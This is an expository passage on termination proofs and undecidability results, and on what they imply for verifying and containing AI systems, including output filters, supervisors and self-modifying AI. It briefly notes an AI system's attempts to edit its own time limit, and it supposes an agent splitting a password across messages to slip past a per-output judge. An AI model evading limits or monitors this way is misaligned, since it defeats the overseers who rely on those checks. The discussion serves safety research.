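Li and colleagues use a language model in place of the small network. Their tool, RAINFALL, leaves four gaps in a C program, and the model fills them with code that calculates a ranking function and claims about how it behaves. RAINFALL then checks that the original program is unchanged and that the claims are complete, and uses UAutomizer to check that they hold in every run. If a check fails, the model gets the error and tries again, up to five times.

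The check for changes turned out to be necessary. In the example with two phases, a model could replace x = x − y with x = x − 1 and offer x as the ranking function, but the proof would then be valid for a different program. A model might also offer (−y, x − 2) instead of (−y, x). UAutomizer finds that this fails at x = 1 and y = 1, where both components are already negative although the loop is still running. The model can use this counterexample to correct its guess.

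RAINFALL, using the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proved termination for 333 of 358 programs (93%), compared with 311 for PROTON. Together the two tools solved 346. RAINFALL solved 302 programs on its first attempt and another 31 on retries. On a subset of 170 programs, it solved 163 with GPT-5.5 and 161 with DeepSeek.

These results are newer than those of Sultan and colleagues, and each success comes with a checked proof. But the two sets of results are not comparable, because all 358 programs terminate and have a single loop, and RAINFALL can't prove that a program runs forever. Li and colleagues also found that the checker, UAutomizer, was often the obstacle. RAINFALL failed to solve nine programs in one of its two test sets. Three of them had correct ranking functions, but UAutomizer could confirm these only when it had ten minutes instead of one.

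### When the network is part of the loop

In all these methods, the network helps write the proof but has no role in the program. If a network controls a robot, however, it is part of the loop, and a proof that the robot reaches its goal must account for everything the network might output.

Such a proof needs a set of starting states, a goal and a model of how each action changes the state, including the largest possible disturbance. It also needs the network's exact weights, so that a solver can bound its output. If the network takes camera images as input, the proof needs a description of every image the camera could produce in each state, which nobody has for an ordinary street. Many proofs therefore assume that the network receives the state directly, as a few numbers.

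A small example shows how the parts fit together. A robot starts at most 10 metres from its dock and has to get within half a metre. At each step, a network reads the distance x and moves the robot forward by

u(x) = max(x, 0) − max(x − 1, 0) metres,

and the wind can push it back by up to 0.1 metres. If we can prove that u is at least 0.5 for every x from 0.5 to 10, then x is a ranking function. It falls by at least 0.4 metres per step, so the robot docks within 24 steps.

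Bounding the two terms separately doesn't prove this. The first lies between 0.5 and 10 and the second between 0 and 9, which shows only that u is between −8.5 and 10. If we instead split the range at x = 1, each neuron is either on or off throughout each part. Below 1, u equals x, which is at least 0.5. Above 1, u equals x − (x − 1), which is 1. This completes the proof, but it depends on the model of the wind. If the wind could push the robot back by a metre at every step, it could hold the robot in place forever.

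Each neuron of this kind can double the number of cases, so 300 neurons can give up to 2^300 cases. Solvers rule out most cases without examining them, but Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network.

If the disturbances are random, there may be no quantity that falls at every step. The probabilistic counterpart of a ranking function is a ranking supermartingale, a quantity V that is never negative and falls on average by at least some fixed amount ε until the system reaches its goal:

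expected next V ≤ present V − ε

The system then reaches its goal with probability 1, in at most V/ε steps on average. Aleksandar Chakarov and Sriram Sankaranarayanan introduced this method for programs in 2013.

For example, suppose that at each step a robot on slippery ground moves one metre towards its dock with probability 0.7 and one metre away with probability 0.3. Its distance falls by an average of 0.4 metres per step, so from 10 metres away it takes an average of 25 steps to arrive. The number of steps has no maximum, since the robot could slip any number of times in a row. If the probabilities are instead 0.4 towards the dock and 0.6 away, and there is no wall behind the robot, the distance rises on average and the chance that the robot ever arrives is (2/3)^10, or 1.7%.

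In 2022, Mathias Lechner and colleagues trained networks to act as ranking supermartingales for systems that other networks control. As with ordinary ranking functions, a separate check confirms the result. Their examples, including a pendulum that the controller must balance upright, had only two state variables. The check divides the possible states into small cells, so the computation it needs grows quickly with the number of variables. With 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and twelve give 10^24.

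Other tools avoid the grid by calculating a region that contains every state the system could reach over a short period. If the whole region lies inside the goal at some moment, the system is certain to reach the goal. This is one case where a bounded check proves termination. In ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for such tools, one of the larger tasks is a simulated quadcopter with twelve state variables that flies for a few seconds.

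An agent built on a language model is far outside this range, because its model has billions of parameters and its environment may include web pages that change and people who reply. But proving that such an agent stops can be easy if the proof doesn't depend on what the model outputs. The NVIDIA assistant that asked again after every empty answer had no ranking function unless someone could prove that the model would eventually return some text. If a counter starts at ten, falls by one at each attempt and ends the loop at zero, the counter is a ranking function, provided that each call ends and the model can't change the counter. The proof shows that the loop stops, but the assistant may still have no answer when it does.

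## What undecidability implies for verifying that an AI system is safe

A proof that a system stops doesn't show that it is safe, because safety depends on what the system does before it stops. A robot can reach its dock on time and still injure someone on the way. The halting theorem extends to nearly every question about what a system does, and some researchers have concluded from this that nobody can ever verify that an advanced AI is safe. That conclusion depends on assumptions beyond the theorem, some of which are false for systems that people build.

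### Rice's theorem

Suppose the control software of a chemical plant must never output the command OPEN_VALVE. We would like a checker that reads any program and always answers correctly whether the program can ever output this command. To see why no such checker exists, take any program p and any input x, and write a new program that ignores its own input and does the following:

1. Run p on x and discard anything that p outputs.
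2. Output OPEN_VALVE.

The new program reaches the second line and outputs the forbidden command if and only if p stops on x. We could therefore use the checker's answer about the new program to determine whether p stops on x. This would work for any p and x, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved the general result that no algorithm can decide, for arbitrary programs, any property of what they compute that some programs have and others lack. The proof uses a silent program, which never outputs anything, and a program q, chosen so that exactly one of the two has the property. A new program runs p on x, discards the result, and then runs q on the new program's input. It computes the same function as q if p stops, and the same function as the silent program if p doesn't. A checker for the property could therefore tell whether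 p stops, which would again solve the halting problem. In the valve example, the silent program is safe and q always outputs OPEN_VALVE.

The theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes, so an algorithm can still count the lines in a program's text. The theorem also rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A cautious checker could approve a program only if its text contains no instruction that could produce OPEN_VALVE. Every program it approves is safe, but it rejects some safe programs, such as one in which the instruction is in a branch that never runs. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) is accurate because it includes the word "every".

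It is easier to confirm danger than safety. If a program can output OPEN_VALVE on some input, we can eventually discover this by running it for one step on the first input, then two steps on each of the first two inputs, and so on. If the program is safe, this search never ends. No other method can confirm the safety of every safe program either, because running it alongside this search would let us decide, for every program, whether it is safe, which is impossible.

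### The containment argument

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the paper in 2021, and it received a lot of press attention. It assumes that a superintelligence would include a program that can run anything a universal Turing machine can, on inputs that might be as complex as the state of the world. To contain such an AI strictly, we would have to determine beforehand whether a program it runs will harm people. Replacing "output OPEN_VALVE" with "harm people" in the proof above shows that no algorithm can always do this.

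*Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, accepts the proof but not the conclusion, because Rice's theorem is about arbitrary programs, while engineers want to verify particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is completely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

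Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that the AI can run any program, since verifying the AI would then seem to require verifying all programs. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that even an AI better than humans at all their routine tasks wouldn't need to run them. This answer was more convincing in 2021 than it is now, because the assumption is close to true for today's coding agents. They write and run programs as their main work, and users can give them any Python program to run.

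Even so, the conclusion doesn't follow. CSER's examples of successful verification include a proof that an operating system is correctly implemented. An operating system runs whatever its users install, so a proof about it has to hold for arbitrary programs. Such a proof might show that no program can write to another program's memory. This is possible because the proof concerns the operating system's own fixed code and doesn't require predicting what the other programs will attempt.

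We can do the same with the valve by putting any program p inside a wrapper that passes on all of p's outputs except OPEN_VALVE. The wrapped program never outputs that command, whatever p does and whether or not p halts. It can therefore be easy to prevent an output even when no algorithm can predict, for every program, whether the output will occur.

Harm to people is much harder to block than a single command, because nobody can list all the outputs that might cause it. This is a serious obstacle to containment, but it doesn't come from Rice's theorem. CSER also cautions that an AI whose behaviour is predictable in principle may still surprise its makers, since complex programs often have unintended consequences.

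*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) makes the broader claim that any sufficiently expressive AI will be unpredictable because of the theorems of Gödel and Turing. But a system that can run undecidable computations can still be predictable in most of its work. For example, Python can express every computation, but it is easy to predict that `print(2 + 2)` will print 4.

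### Traits that Rice's theorem does not cover

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, found a different gap in the containment argument. He calls any set of Turing machines a trait. A trait is semantic if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it, and syntactic otherwise. For example, "doubles its input" is semantic and "has ten states" is syntactic. Rice's theorem makes a semantic trait undecidable unless every machine has it or none does, but it doesn't apply to syntactic traits.

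Fox argues that several traits people want in an AI are syntactic, meaning that they depend on how a program runs and not only on the function it computes. Intelligence probably requires some speed, since ChatGPT would have impressed few people if it had taken a year to answer each question. Two programs can give the same answers at different speeds, so any trait that includes a speed limit is syntactic. Fox's definition of containment also covers how the machine works. A machine might write a secret on its tape, erase it, and then output something harmless. Anyone watching the tape could read the secret, although another machine could compute the same function without ever writing it down.

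Fox therefore considers it an open question whether containment is decidable, though he accepts that it is undecidable under the original argument's definition, which depends only on outputs. He also shows that a syntactic trait can be undecidable. For example, an undecidable trait stays undecidable when a finite list of exceptions is added. If an algorithm could decide the trait "never outputs OPEN_VALVE, or is one of these three programs", we could correct its answers for the three programs and so decide whether any given program ever outputs OPEN_VALVE, which is impossible.

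Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine will ever print a given symbol, and this result applies to containment in Fox's sense. If that symbol is the secret and an observer can read the tape, then no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine will keep the secret.

Whether an algorithm can check a speed limit depends on the limit. An algorithm can decide whether a Turing machine always stops within 1,000 steps, because the machine can read only about 1,000 squares of its input in that time, which leaves finitely many cases to test. But no algorithm can decide whether a machine's running time on inputs of length n always stays below some fixed multiple of n². For example, a machine might simulate another program for n steps and then waste n³ steps if that program has stopped. This machine stays within such a limit only if the other program runs forever.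 Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply to a requirement that an AI be fast, but whether the AI meets that requirement can still be undecidable.

### Building machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues agree in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) that no algorithm can check whether an arbitrary AI is aligned. They want designers to build systems that are checkable from the start, and their first requirement is that the system always halts. *Scientific Reports* published the work in 2025 under a stronger title, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

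Melo and colleagues assume that we already have a judge, a program J(i, o) that returns True if the output o is acceptable for the input i. An AI is aligned if the judge accepts its output for every input. Outer alignment is the problem of writing a judge that captures what people want. Inner alignment, which they address, is the problem of making sure that the AI satisfies the judge.

The construction combines a finite number of simple operations that always finish, such as addition and multiplication. A feedforward network is an example. If its input has L bits, inner alignment is decidable, because we can run the network on each of the 2^L possible inputs and give every result to the judge.

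Testing every possible input is practical only when inputs are very small. A 64-bit input can hold eight characters of text, and a computer that tested a billion such inputs per second would need 585 years to test them all. A black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which allows about 10^236 different pictures. Melo and colleagues mention that one could instead examine each region of inputs on which the network behaves linearly. This can be much faster, but the number of regions can also grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

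The limit on the size of the input is as important as the guarantee that the network halts. Here is a program that reads a number n of any length and always halts:

1. Run p for n steps.
2. If p has stopped by then, output OPEN_VALVE. Otherwise output OK.

If a program is safe when another program, p, never stops and unsafe when p eventually stops, then deciding whether it is safe requires deciding whether p stops. No algorithm can do this for every p. Melo and colleagues write that if halting is decidable for autonomous systems, their other properties become decidable too. This is true of their network, which takes a fixed number of input bits, L, but not of systems that accept inputs of any length.

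Instead of testing every input, they mainly propose a filter that gives each output to the judge before releasing it. If the judge rejects the output, the filter replaces it with a default that the judge accepts. This takes one call to the judge per output instead of 2^L calls in advance, and the judge accepts the system's final output for every input. In one of their examples, a network estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. If the network outputs 1.3, a filter can change it to 1, which is a valid probability.

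That example also shows that the guarantee covers only what the judge checks. The filter guarantees a number between 0 and 1, but the picture may still be of a dog. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. They also assume that some acceptable output exists for every input. A chatbot can usually decline to answer, but a car that is about to hit something may have no action that is always safe.

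If the AI writes programs, the judge's task can again be undecidable. Suppose an agent outputs a script, and the judge has to return True exactly when running the script would never open the valve. This judge would be the impossible checker from the start of the section. A cautious judge could reject every script it can't prove safe, but it would also block some harmless ones. Alternatively, the filter could let the script run and judge each command it sends to the valve. That works for a valve, but it is harder when a combination of harmless-looking commands causes the damage.

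Melo and colleagues raise a similar problem with agents, which may run forever even if every call to the model halts. The judge could also approve each output even though the whole sequence is unacceptable. For example, an agent could send half of a password in one message and the other half in the next. Melo and colleagues therefore want the agent as a whole to reach a final state within a limited number of steps.

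A filter can block bad outputs without a guarantee that the system halts, because it can check the outputs of an endless process one at a time, as long as each check finishes. The system does have to halt if the filter can only check a complete result, or if running indefinitely is itself harmful, as when an agent uses up money or memory. Melo and colleagues state that a guarantee of halting makes alignment decidable but doesn't make the system aligned.

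### One finite system or all finite systems

These theorems assume unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. An isolated computer with M bits either stops or repeats a state within 2^M steps, so we could find out whether it ever outputs OPEN_VALVE by watching it for that long. Melo and colleagues object that this takes a much bigger computer than the one being checked, and that checking the bigger computer would take one that is bigger still. They suggest designing systems so that the number of steps is about 2^80 instead of 2^1,000,000. That limit is still very generous, because 2^80 steps would take 38 million years at a billion steps per second.

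In the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that being finite does not make a system verifiable, even in principle. The argument relies on a theorem about finite structures that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them, such as a group of computers and the cables that connect them. First-order logic can describe it with sentences about "every object" and "some object", such as "every computer has a cable to some other computer". For a single finite structure, we can check any such sentence by going through the objects. But Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such sentence, whether it is true in all finite structures.

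The proof describes the run of a Turing machine as a table, with one row for each moment and one column for each square of the tape. A run that stops after 12 steps fits in a table with 13 rows. We can write a sentence S that is true of a table if:

- the first row shows the machine's starting position,
- each later row follows from the one above it by the machine's rules,
- some row shows the machine in its halting state.

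If the machine halts, some finite structure satisfies S. If it runs forever, none does, so "not S" is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that could decide which sentences are true in all finite structures would therefore solve the halting problem.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes that Melo and colleagues can certify one finite configuration at a time but can't get a guarantee that covers all of them. The following table separates the cases:

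| Question | Can an algorithm always answer it? |
|---|---|
| Is this isolated computer with M bits safe? | Yes, but it may take 2^M steps |
| Is this design safe in every configuration up to a given size? | Yes, but there may be far too many to check |
| Is an arbitrary design safe in finite configurations of every size? | No |

Gumbau Mezquita's argument is a good reply to anyone who believes that finiteness alone makes every safety question decidable. But a company that runs an AI in its own data centre needs only the second kind of guarantee, because it knows the maximum amount of memory. The question is then decidable, though checking every configuration would still take far too much computation. Gumbau Mezquita answers that the guarantee must also cover whatever configuration the AI produces next by modifying itself. This answer is stronger for an agent that can rent more servers, since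 its memory may have no fixed limit.

The third answer is also about arbitrary designs, so CSER's reply applies to it. For a particular design, one proof can cover every size. For example, the proof that a two-state automaton computes parity holds for strings of any length.

Gumbau Mezquita adds that verifying even one finite structure can be intractable. He shows that for some specifications the task is PSPACE-hard, like planning with yes-or-no facts. Assuming that P ≠ PSPACE, he infers that some specifications have no sub-exponential checking method. This doesn't follow, because the assumption rules out only polynomial-time methods. It doesn't exclude a method that takes n^(log n) steps, which is slower than any polynomial-time method but far faster than an exponential one.

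### Safety after self-modification

Gumbau Mezquita also asks whether a safety certificate still holds after an AI rewrites itself. He represents self-modification as a computable rule Φ that turns the code of each version into the code of the next. Under certain conditions on Φ, he proves that no algorithm can decide for every program whether Φ preserves its safety status. He applies Rice's theorem to the property "has the same status before and after Φ", which some functions have and others lack.

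He concludes from this that no algorithm can determine whether the next version will be safe, even if we know the current one is. He also concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes can have a lasting certificate, so general AI can't have one.

His own example contradicts the first conclusion. In it, a program counts as "safe" if it has an output for every input, and Φ removes every output except the one for input 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so if we know that the current version is safe, we know that the modification will make it unsafe. Only the safety of the current version is undecidable here.

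The conclusion does hold for other kinds of self-modification. Suppose "safe" means answering question 1 correctly, and the next version will answer question 1 the way the current version answers question 2. Even if we know that the current version answers question 1 correctly, no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will answer question 2 correctly, or whether it will answer at all.

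The second conclusion is too strong. Suppose every version of an AI runs inside the wrapper that blocks OPEN_VALVE, and no version can change the wrapper. We can still prove that no version will open the valve, even if the program inside keeps changing what it computes forever, because the proof depends only on the wrapper. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting Φ in this way avoids his theorem, and he counts it as a loss of some capacity for self-improvement. In this case the loss is small. But it may be hard to stop the AI from changing the wrapper, as the AI Scientist's attempts to edit its own time limit suggest.

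Two of his other arguments concern testing and supervision. For any checker that approves a system whenever it behaves correctly on a finite set of inputs, he constructs a system that behaves well on those inputs and badly on others. This is a sound warning about safety tests. He wrongly extends it to every checker that finishes in finite time, because a checker that reads the code can prove facts about infinitely many inputs.

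He also argues that one AI can't solve the problem by supervising another, since an adequate supervisor would have to be as powerful as the AI it supervises and would need a supervisor of its own. But a supervisor that only checks proofs can be much weaker, like the solvers that checked ranking functions proposed by neural networks. A powerful AI could likewise be required to supply a proof of safety that a small, fixed program can check. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this method and objects that it would stop the AI from taking safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

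He acknowledges that none of his theorems shows that any particular system is unsafe. He writes that whether a deployed system will ever fail in the ways he describes is an empirical question.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A checker that may answer "don't know" can avoid mistakes, but there will be some programs that it can't classify and its users can. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, presented this as a conflict between safety, trust and AGI. They changed the terms for the version at FORC 2026, a conference on responsible computing. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a system can answer a question or abstain, and the three terms have strict definitions:

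- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct.
- A group of people trust a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a task, the system has some chance of solving it.

Panigrahy and Sharan prove that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest case, the system A always finishes and gives the same answer to the same question. They use a program G like the one that forces a sound termination tool to output "unknown". G runs A on G's own text, loops forever if A outputs "halts", and stops otherwise. An accurate A therefore never outputs "halts" for G, so G stops. Anyone who trusts A can prove that G stops, but A can't output the right answer.

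The new element is that the human proof depends on trusting A to be accurate. Someone who doesn't trust A can't complete the proof, because A might wrongly output "halts" and send G into its loop.

Panigrahy and Sharan extend the theorem to systems that use randomness, to planning, and to the question of whether a program ever enters a harmful state. They also show that even if a system's probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the correct value, the system must abstain on some program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99.

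Another of their results applies to finite computers. Suppose a program asks A whether it will stop within T steps. If A answers that it won't, the program stops, and otherwise it loops forever. An accurate A can't give this answer early, because the program would then stop within the limit. If T is a trillion, A must work for nearly a trillion steps or abstain. The time limit makes the question decidable, since we could run the program for T steps, but a person who trusts A still has an advantage over it, because they can prove in a few lines that the program won't stop in time.

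Panigrahy and Sharan point out that these are worst cases and that an accurate, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Looser definitions of the three terms might be compatible and still useful. They note that a new version of A, trained to handle G, would have its own G. They don't claim that human reasoning is better than AI in general.

The theorem's comparison is also uneven, because the person judges A from outside, while A has to answer a question about a program that reverses its answer. A second AI that trusted A could prove as easily as a person that G stops. People can be in A's position too. If someone asks you "Will you answer 'no' to this question?", neither "yes" nor "no" is correct, although a bystander can predict that you won't answer correctly. The theorem is therefore better evidence that no reasoner can answer every question about itself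 than that humans can do something machines can't.

A safety checker loses very little by abstaining on G, since nobody needs to run G. Abstaining would matter more if ordinary software behaved like G. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest, somewhat speculatively, that programs that call the AI system itself may not be implausible once such systems have general-purpose abilities. An agent that runs a checker on its next script, then rewrites the script depending on the result, would already be similar to G.

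## Ways to bound computation, and what each bound costs

Forcing a computation to end removes the need to predict whether it will. An operator can let a system run any program and stop it at a limit on steps, tokens, time, memory, money or planning horizon, but this may interrupt useful work. A designer can instead use a language in which every program ends, but this makes some programs impossible to write and others very awkward.

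### Limits from outside

An outside limit gives the program a ranking function, namely the remaining allowance, so the run ends whatever the program does. But each kind of limit covers only what it counts:

| Limit on | What it stops | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Steps or calls | An agent that keeps calling its model | A single step that takes hours |
| Tokens | Repetitive text | A script that keeps running after the model stops writing |
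| Time | Any process on a machine the operator controls | Heavy use of resources before the deadline |
| Memory | A breadth-first search through endless new states | A loop that returns to the same states |
| Money | Purchases from the operator's account | Resources that somebody else pays for |
| Planning horizon | A search for longer and longer plans | A huge number of short plans |

A planning horizon limits how many actions ahead a planner searches. With ten possible actions at each step and a horizon of 20, there are 10^20 sequences to try, so the search is finite but still needs a time limit. A horizon can also lead to worse plans. A chess program that searches six moves ahead may sacrifice a pawn to delay the loss of its queen until the seventh move, because that loss is then outside the search.

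### Ethereum's gas

Ethereum is a network of computers that run shared programs. Each computer checks the others' work by repeating it, so one endless program could stall the whole network. Ethereum's machine language allows arbitrary loops, and the network bounds them by charging for every instruction in units called gas.

Ethereum charges for each instruction a program runs, in units called gas. For most of its history, adding two numbers has cost 3 gas and storing a new value about 20,000. The user who starts a run sets a gas limit and pays for the gas the run uses. Suppose the limit is 100,000. The network deducts a basic charge of 21,000, and the program then enters an endless loop of three instructions that cost 12 gas per pass. It completes 6,583 passes and runs out of gas. The network undoes all the program's changes, but the user still pays for the gas. The network also limits the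 total gas in each batch of runs, so even a user with unlimited money can't keep a program running forever.

If a program calls another program, both draw on the same allowance, so splitting a computation into parts doesn't get around the limit. But each instruction's price has to reflect the work it requires. In 2016, attackers flooded the Ethereum network with cheap instructions that forced computers to do slow disk reads, and the developers had to raise the prices.

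### Languages in which every program ends

Meyer and Ritchie (1967), in *The complexity of loop programs*, describe a language with only five kinds of instruction. A program can copy a number, add 1 to it, set it to 0, start a loop or end a loop. This program doubles X:

LOOP X
 X = X + 1
END

The computer reads X once, when the loop starts. If X is 5, the loop adds 1 to X five times, and X ends at 10. If the computer checked X again on each pass, the loop would never end, because each pass would also increase X.

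The program's text also gives a limit on its running time. Let f₁(x) = 2x and f₂(x) = 2^x, and let f₃(x) be a tower of x twos, so that f₃(3) = 2^(2^2) = 16. If a program has k instructions and its loops are nested n deep, it takes at most

fₙ(fₙ(…fₙ(x)…)) steps, with fₙ applied k times,

where x is the largest starting number. The doubling program has three instructions and one level of loops, so its limit is 2 × 2 × 2 × x = 8x. It actually takes x steps.

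These limits soon become too large to be useful. Three levels of loops are enough to compute f₃, and f₃(5) has 19,729 digits. Meyer and Ritchie remark that a program that actually needed f₇ steps might as well contain an infinite loop, since it would outlast the Milky Way for inputs above two. They also prove that no algorithm can tell, for every program with three levels of loops, whether it runs much faster than the limit for its nesting level. Some questions about programs are therefore undecidable even in a language where every program halts.

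Recursive programs need a different restriction. A program can count the nodes of a tree by counting those in the left and right branches and adding 1. This always ends because each branch is smaller than the tree. In *Elementary Strong Functional Programming*, Turner (1995) proposes requiring every recursive call to work on a part of the original input, which is called structural recursion. A compiler can check this rule from the program's text, and *A Predicative Analysis of Structural Recursion*, by Abel and Altenkirch, presents a program that does so.

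The rule rejects some ordinary programs. A fast way to compute 3^13 is to keep squaring the base and halving the exponent, but 6 is not a part of 13 in Turner's sense, because his numbers are built up by adding 1. His solution is to convert 13 into its binary digits, 1, 0, 1, 1 from the right, and remove one digit at a time. The base goes through 3, 9, 81 and 6,561, and the program multiplies together the values at which the digit is 1:

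3 × 81 × 6,561 = 1,594,323.

This is as fast as the original. Turner estimates that about 80% of the algorithms people ordinarily write already fit the rule, and conjectures that the rest have equally fast versions that do. He had studied only some examples, though, and found Euclid's algorithm for the greatest common divisor hard to write naturally under the rule.

Euclid's algorithm repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. From 12 and 8 it reaches 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 4 and 0, so the answer is 4. The sum of the two numbers falls each time, which proves that the algorithm ends. We can write it with a preset number of passes by looping 12 + 8 = 20 times and doing nothing once one number is 0, but this wastes the last 17 passes. If both numbers are a million, the original does one subtraction and this version makes two million passes. Someone would have to devise a cleverer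 version to waste fewer.

The Linux operating system uses a more flexible check. Its eBPF feature lets people load small programs, such as network traffic filters, into the core of the system, where an endless loop could freeze the machine. Before such a program runs, a verifier follows the paths the program could take and tracks the possible values. The verifier rejected all loops until 2019. It now accepts a loop if it can follow the loop to its end without checking more than a million instructions. A 20-instruction loop that runs 100 times is well within that limit, but if the same loop runs 100,000 times, the verifier would have to check two million instructions, so it rejects the program even though the loop ends.

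Programmers can keep the verifier from following every pass of a loop by asking the system to repeat the code a preset number of times, up to about eight million. But if a program puts one such loop inside another, the inner code can run about 70 trillion times, which takes almost 20 hours at a billion passes per second.

Some programs, such as operating systems, are meant to run until somebody switches them off. Turner allows this by treating the program's output as an endless list of responses, each of which the program must produce in finite time. An agent that answers messages for years could follow the same rule, which would guarantee that it finishes each reply without limiting how many it sends.

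### What these languages cannot express

A language whose programs all halt always leaves out some function that a computer could compute in finite time. If we can list its programs as p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, one such function is d(n) = pₙ(n) + 1, from the earlier proof that Turing-complete systems must allow endless runs. If the list begins with "always answer 5", "double the input" and "square the input", then d(1) = 6, d(2) = 5 and d(3) = 10. No program in the language computes d, because d differs from the nth program on input n.

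We could add d to the language, but the larger language would have a new list of programs and a new missing function. Choosing a language whose programs nobody can list doesn't help either, because no compiler could always tell whether a text was a valid program. If one could, we could list the programs by checking every text in order.

The argument also shows that the language can't express its own interpreter. If it could, we could write d by running program n on input n and adding 1. Turner suggests accepting this limit and using a series of languages, each able to interpret the ones below it. He points out that nothing prevents such a language from expressing its own compiler, which matters more in practice. The Mathematics and Computation post *A Brown-Palsberg self-interpreter for Gödel's System T* (2016) adds that the result depends on what counts as an interpreter. Under a looser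 definition that Matt Brown and Jens Palsberg had used, practically any such language that can encode numbers and pairs has a self-interpreter. The post treats this as a reason to improve the definition.

An outside limit doesn't exclude d, because a programmer can write d in Python and each run will finish if its budget is large enough. But the budget restricts which problems a program can solve, as the time hierarchy theorem shows. Let t(n) and T(n) be limits on the number of steps for inputs of length n. Assume that a machine can calculate T(n) within about T(n) steps, and that t(n) × log t(n) grows more slowly than T(n). Then some yes-or-no question has an algorithm that takes time proportional to T(n) but none that takes time proportional to t(n). For example, a Turing machine with several tapes can answer some questions in about n³ steps but not in about n².

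The proof uses a program D that reads the text of a program p, runs p on that text for up to T(n) steps, and gives the opposite answer. Suppose a faster program p always gave the same answers as D. If we pad p's text with comments until it is long enough, D has time to finish running p and give the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption. The logarithm in the theorem allows for the extra steps that D needs to simulate p.

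Restricting a programming language can have the same effect as a time limit. *Expressive power of higher-order types or life without cons* considers programs that can read lists but can't build new ones. These programs can decide exactly the yes-or-no questions about lists of bits that are solvable in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the list's length. If functions can also take other functions as inputs, the programs can decide exactly the questions solvable in exponential time. This is a strictly larger set of questions, by the time hierarchy theorem.

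Even a function that a restricted language can express may need a far longer program there. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that this increase has no computable limit. Suppose L is a restricted language and G is the following program in a general language:

1. Take every program in L with at most N symbols and run each of them on x.
2. Output the largest result plus 1.

G always halts, because every program in L does. Its output is larger than that of any L program with up to N symbols, so an L program for the same function must have more than N symbols. Such a program exists if L lets us write out all the shorter programs and take the maximum of their outputs. G can be much shorter, because it needs only an interpreter for L and a short description of N. If G has 10,000 symbols and N is 2^(2^20,000), the shortest equivalent program in L is too long for any computer to store.

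*Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014), a blog post about this result, explains that a program in a restricted language must contain the proof that it ends, whereas a program in a general language can leave the proof to the programmer. The post also notes that the theorem guarantees only that some bad case exists, and that nobody needs to run G. Its practical example is Euclid's algorithm, which takes four lines in a general language but is painful to write with loops that count down by one.

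### Problems that a reasoning budget excludes

The number of reasoning tokens limits what a language model can solve in a similar way. Merrill and Sabharwal, whose transformer writes one token for each step of a Turing machine, compared budgets that grow at different rates with the length n of the input. They proved that t(n) tokens are enough for any yes-or-no question that a Turing machine can answer in t(n) steps. In the other direction, a Turing machine can do whatever the transformer does in roughly t(n)² + n² steps, ignoring logarithms. The table gives a task that each budget probably excludes:

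| Reasoning tokens | When n = 1,000 | Task probably excluded | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | About 10 | Decide whether one-way streets lead from A to B | The task needs more than logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to n | About 1,000 | Check texts against certain grammars with nested phrases | The check needs more than about n² steps |
| Some fixed power of n | 1,000,000 for n² | Decide whether a list of logical conditions can all hold | P ≠ NP |

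A logarithmic budget adds very little. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that it lets a transformer solve only problems that a Turing machine can solve with logarithmic memory. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) tightens this limit for the usual softmax attention to TC⁰, the problems that fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve. This limit probably rules out tracking five cups through a long shuffle.

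With a budget proportional to n, the model can easily track the cups by writing down their new order after each swap, as a finite automaton would. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton this way. The street map becomes solvable with a budget proportional to n². The grammar row is the least certain, because the best known algorithms for the hardest of these grammars take more than n² steps, but nobody has proved that a faster one is impossible.

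If the step budget can be any fixed power of the input length n, transformers can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model for that many steps is probably impractical. Even with this budget, some problems are provably out of reach. Deciding which player can force a win in chess on boards of any size takes exponential time, and the proof uses the time hierarchy theorem.

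In all these cases, the length of the input fixes the number of tokens before the model starts, just as X fixes the number of passes in LOOP X. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that a transformer that simulates every Turing machine can't fix the number of tokens this way and has to stop on a special token instead.

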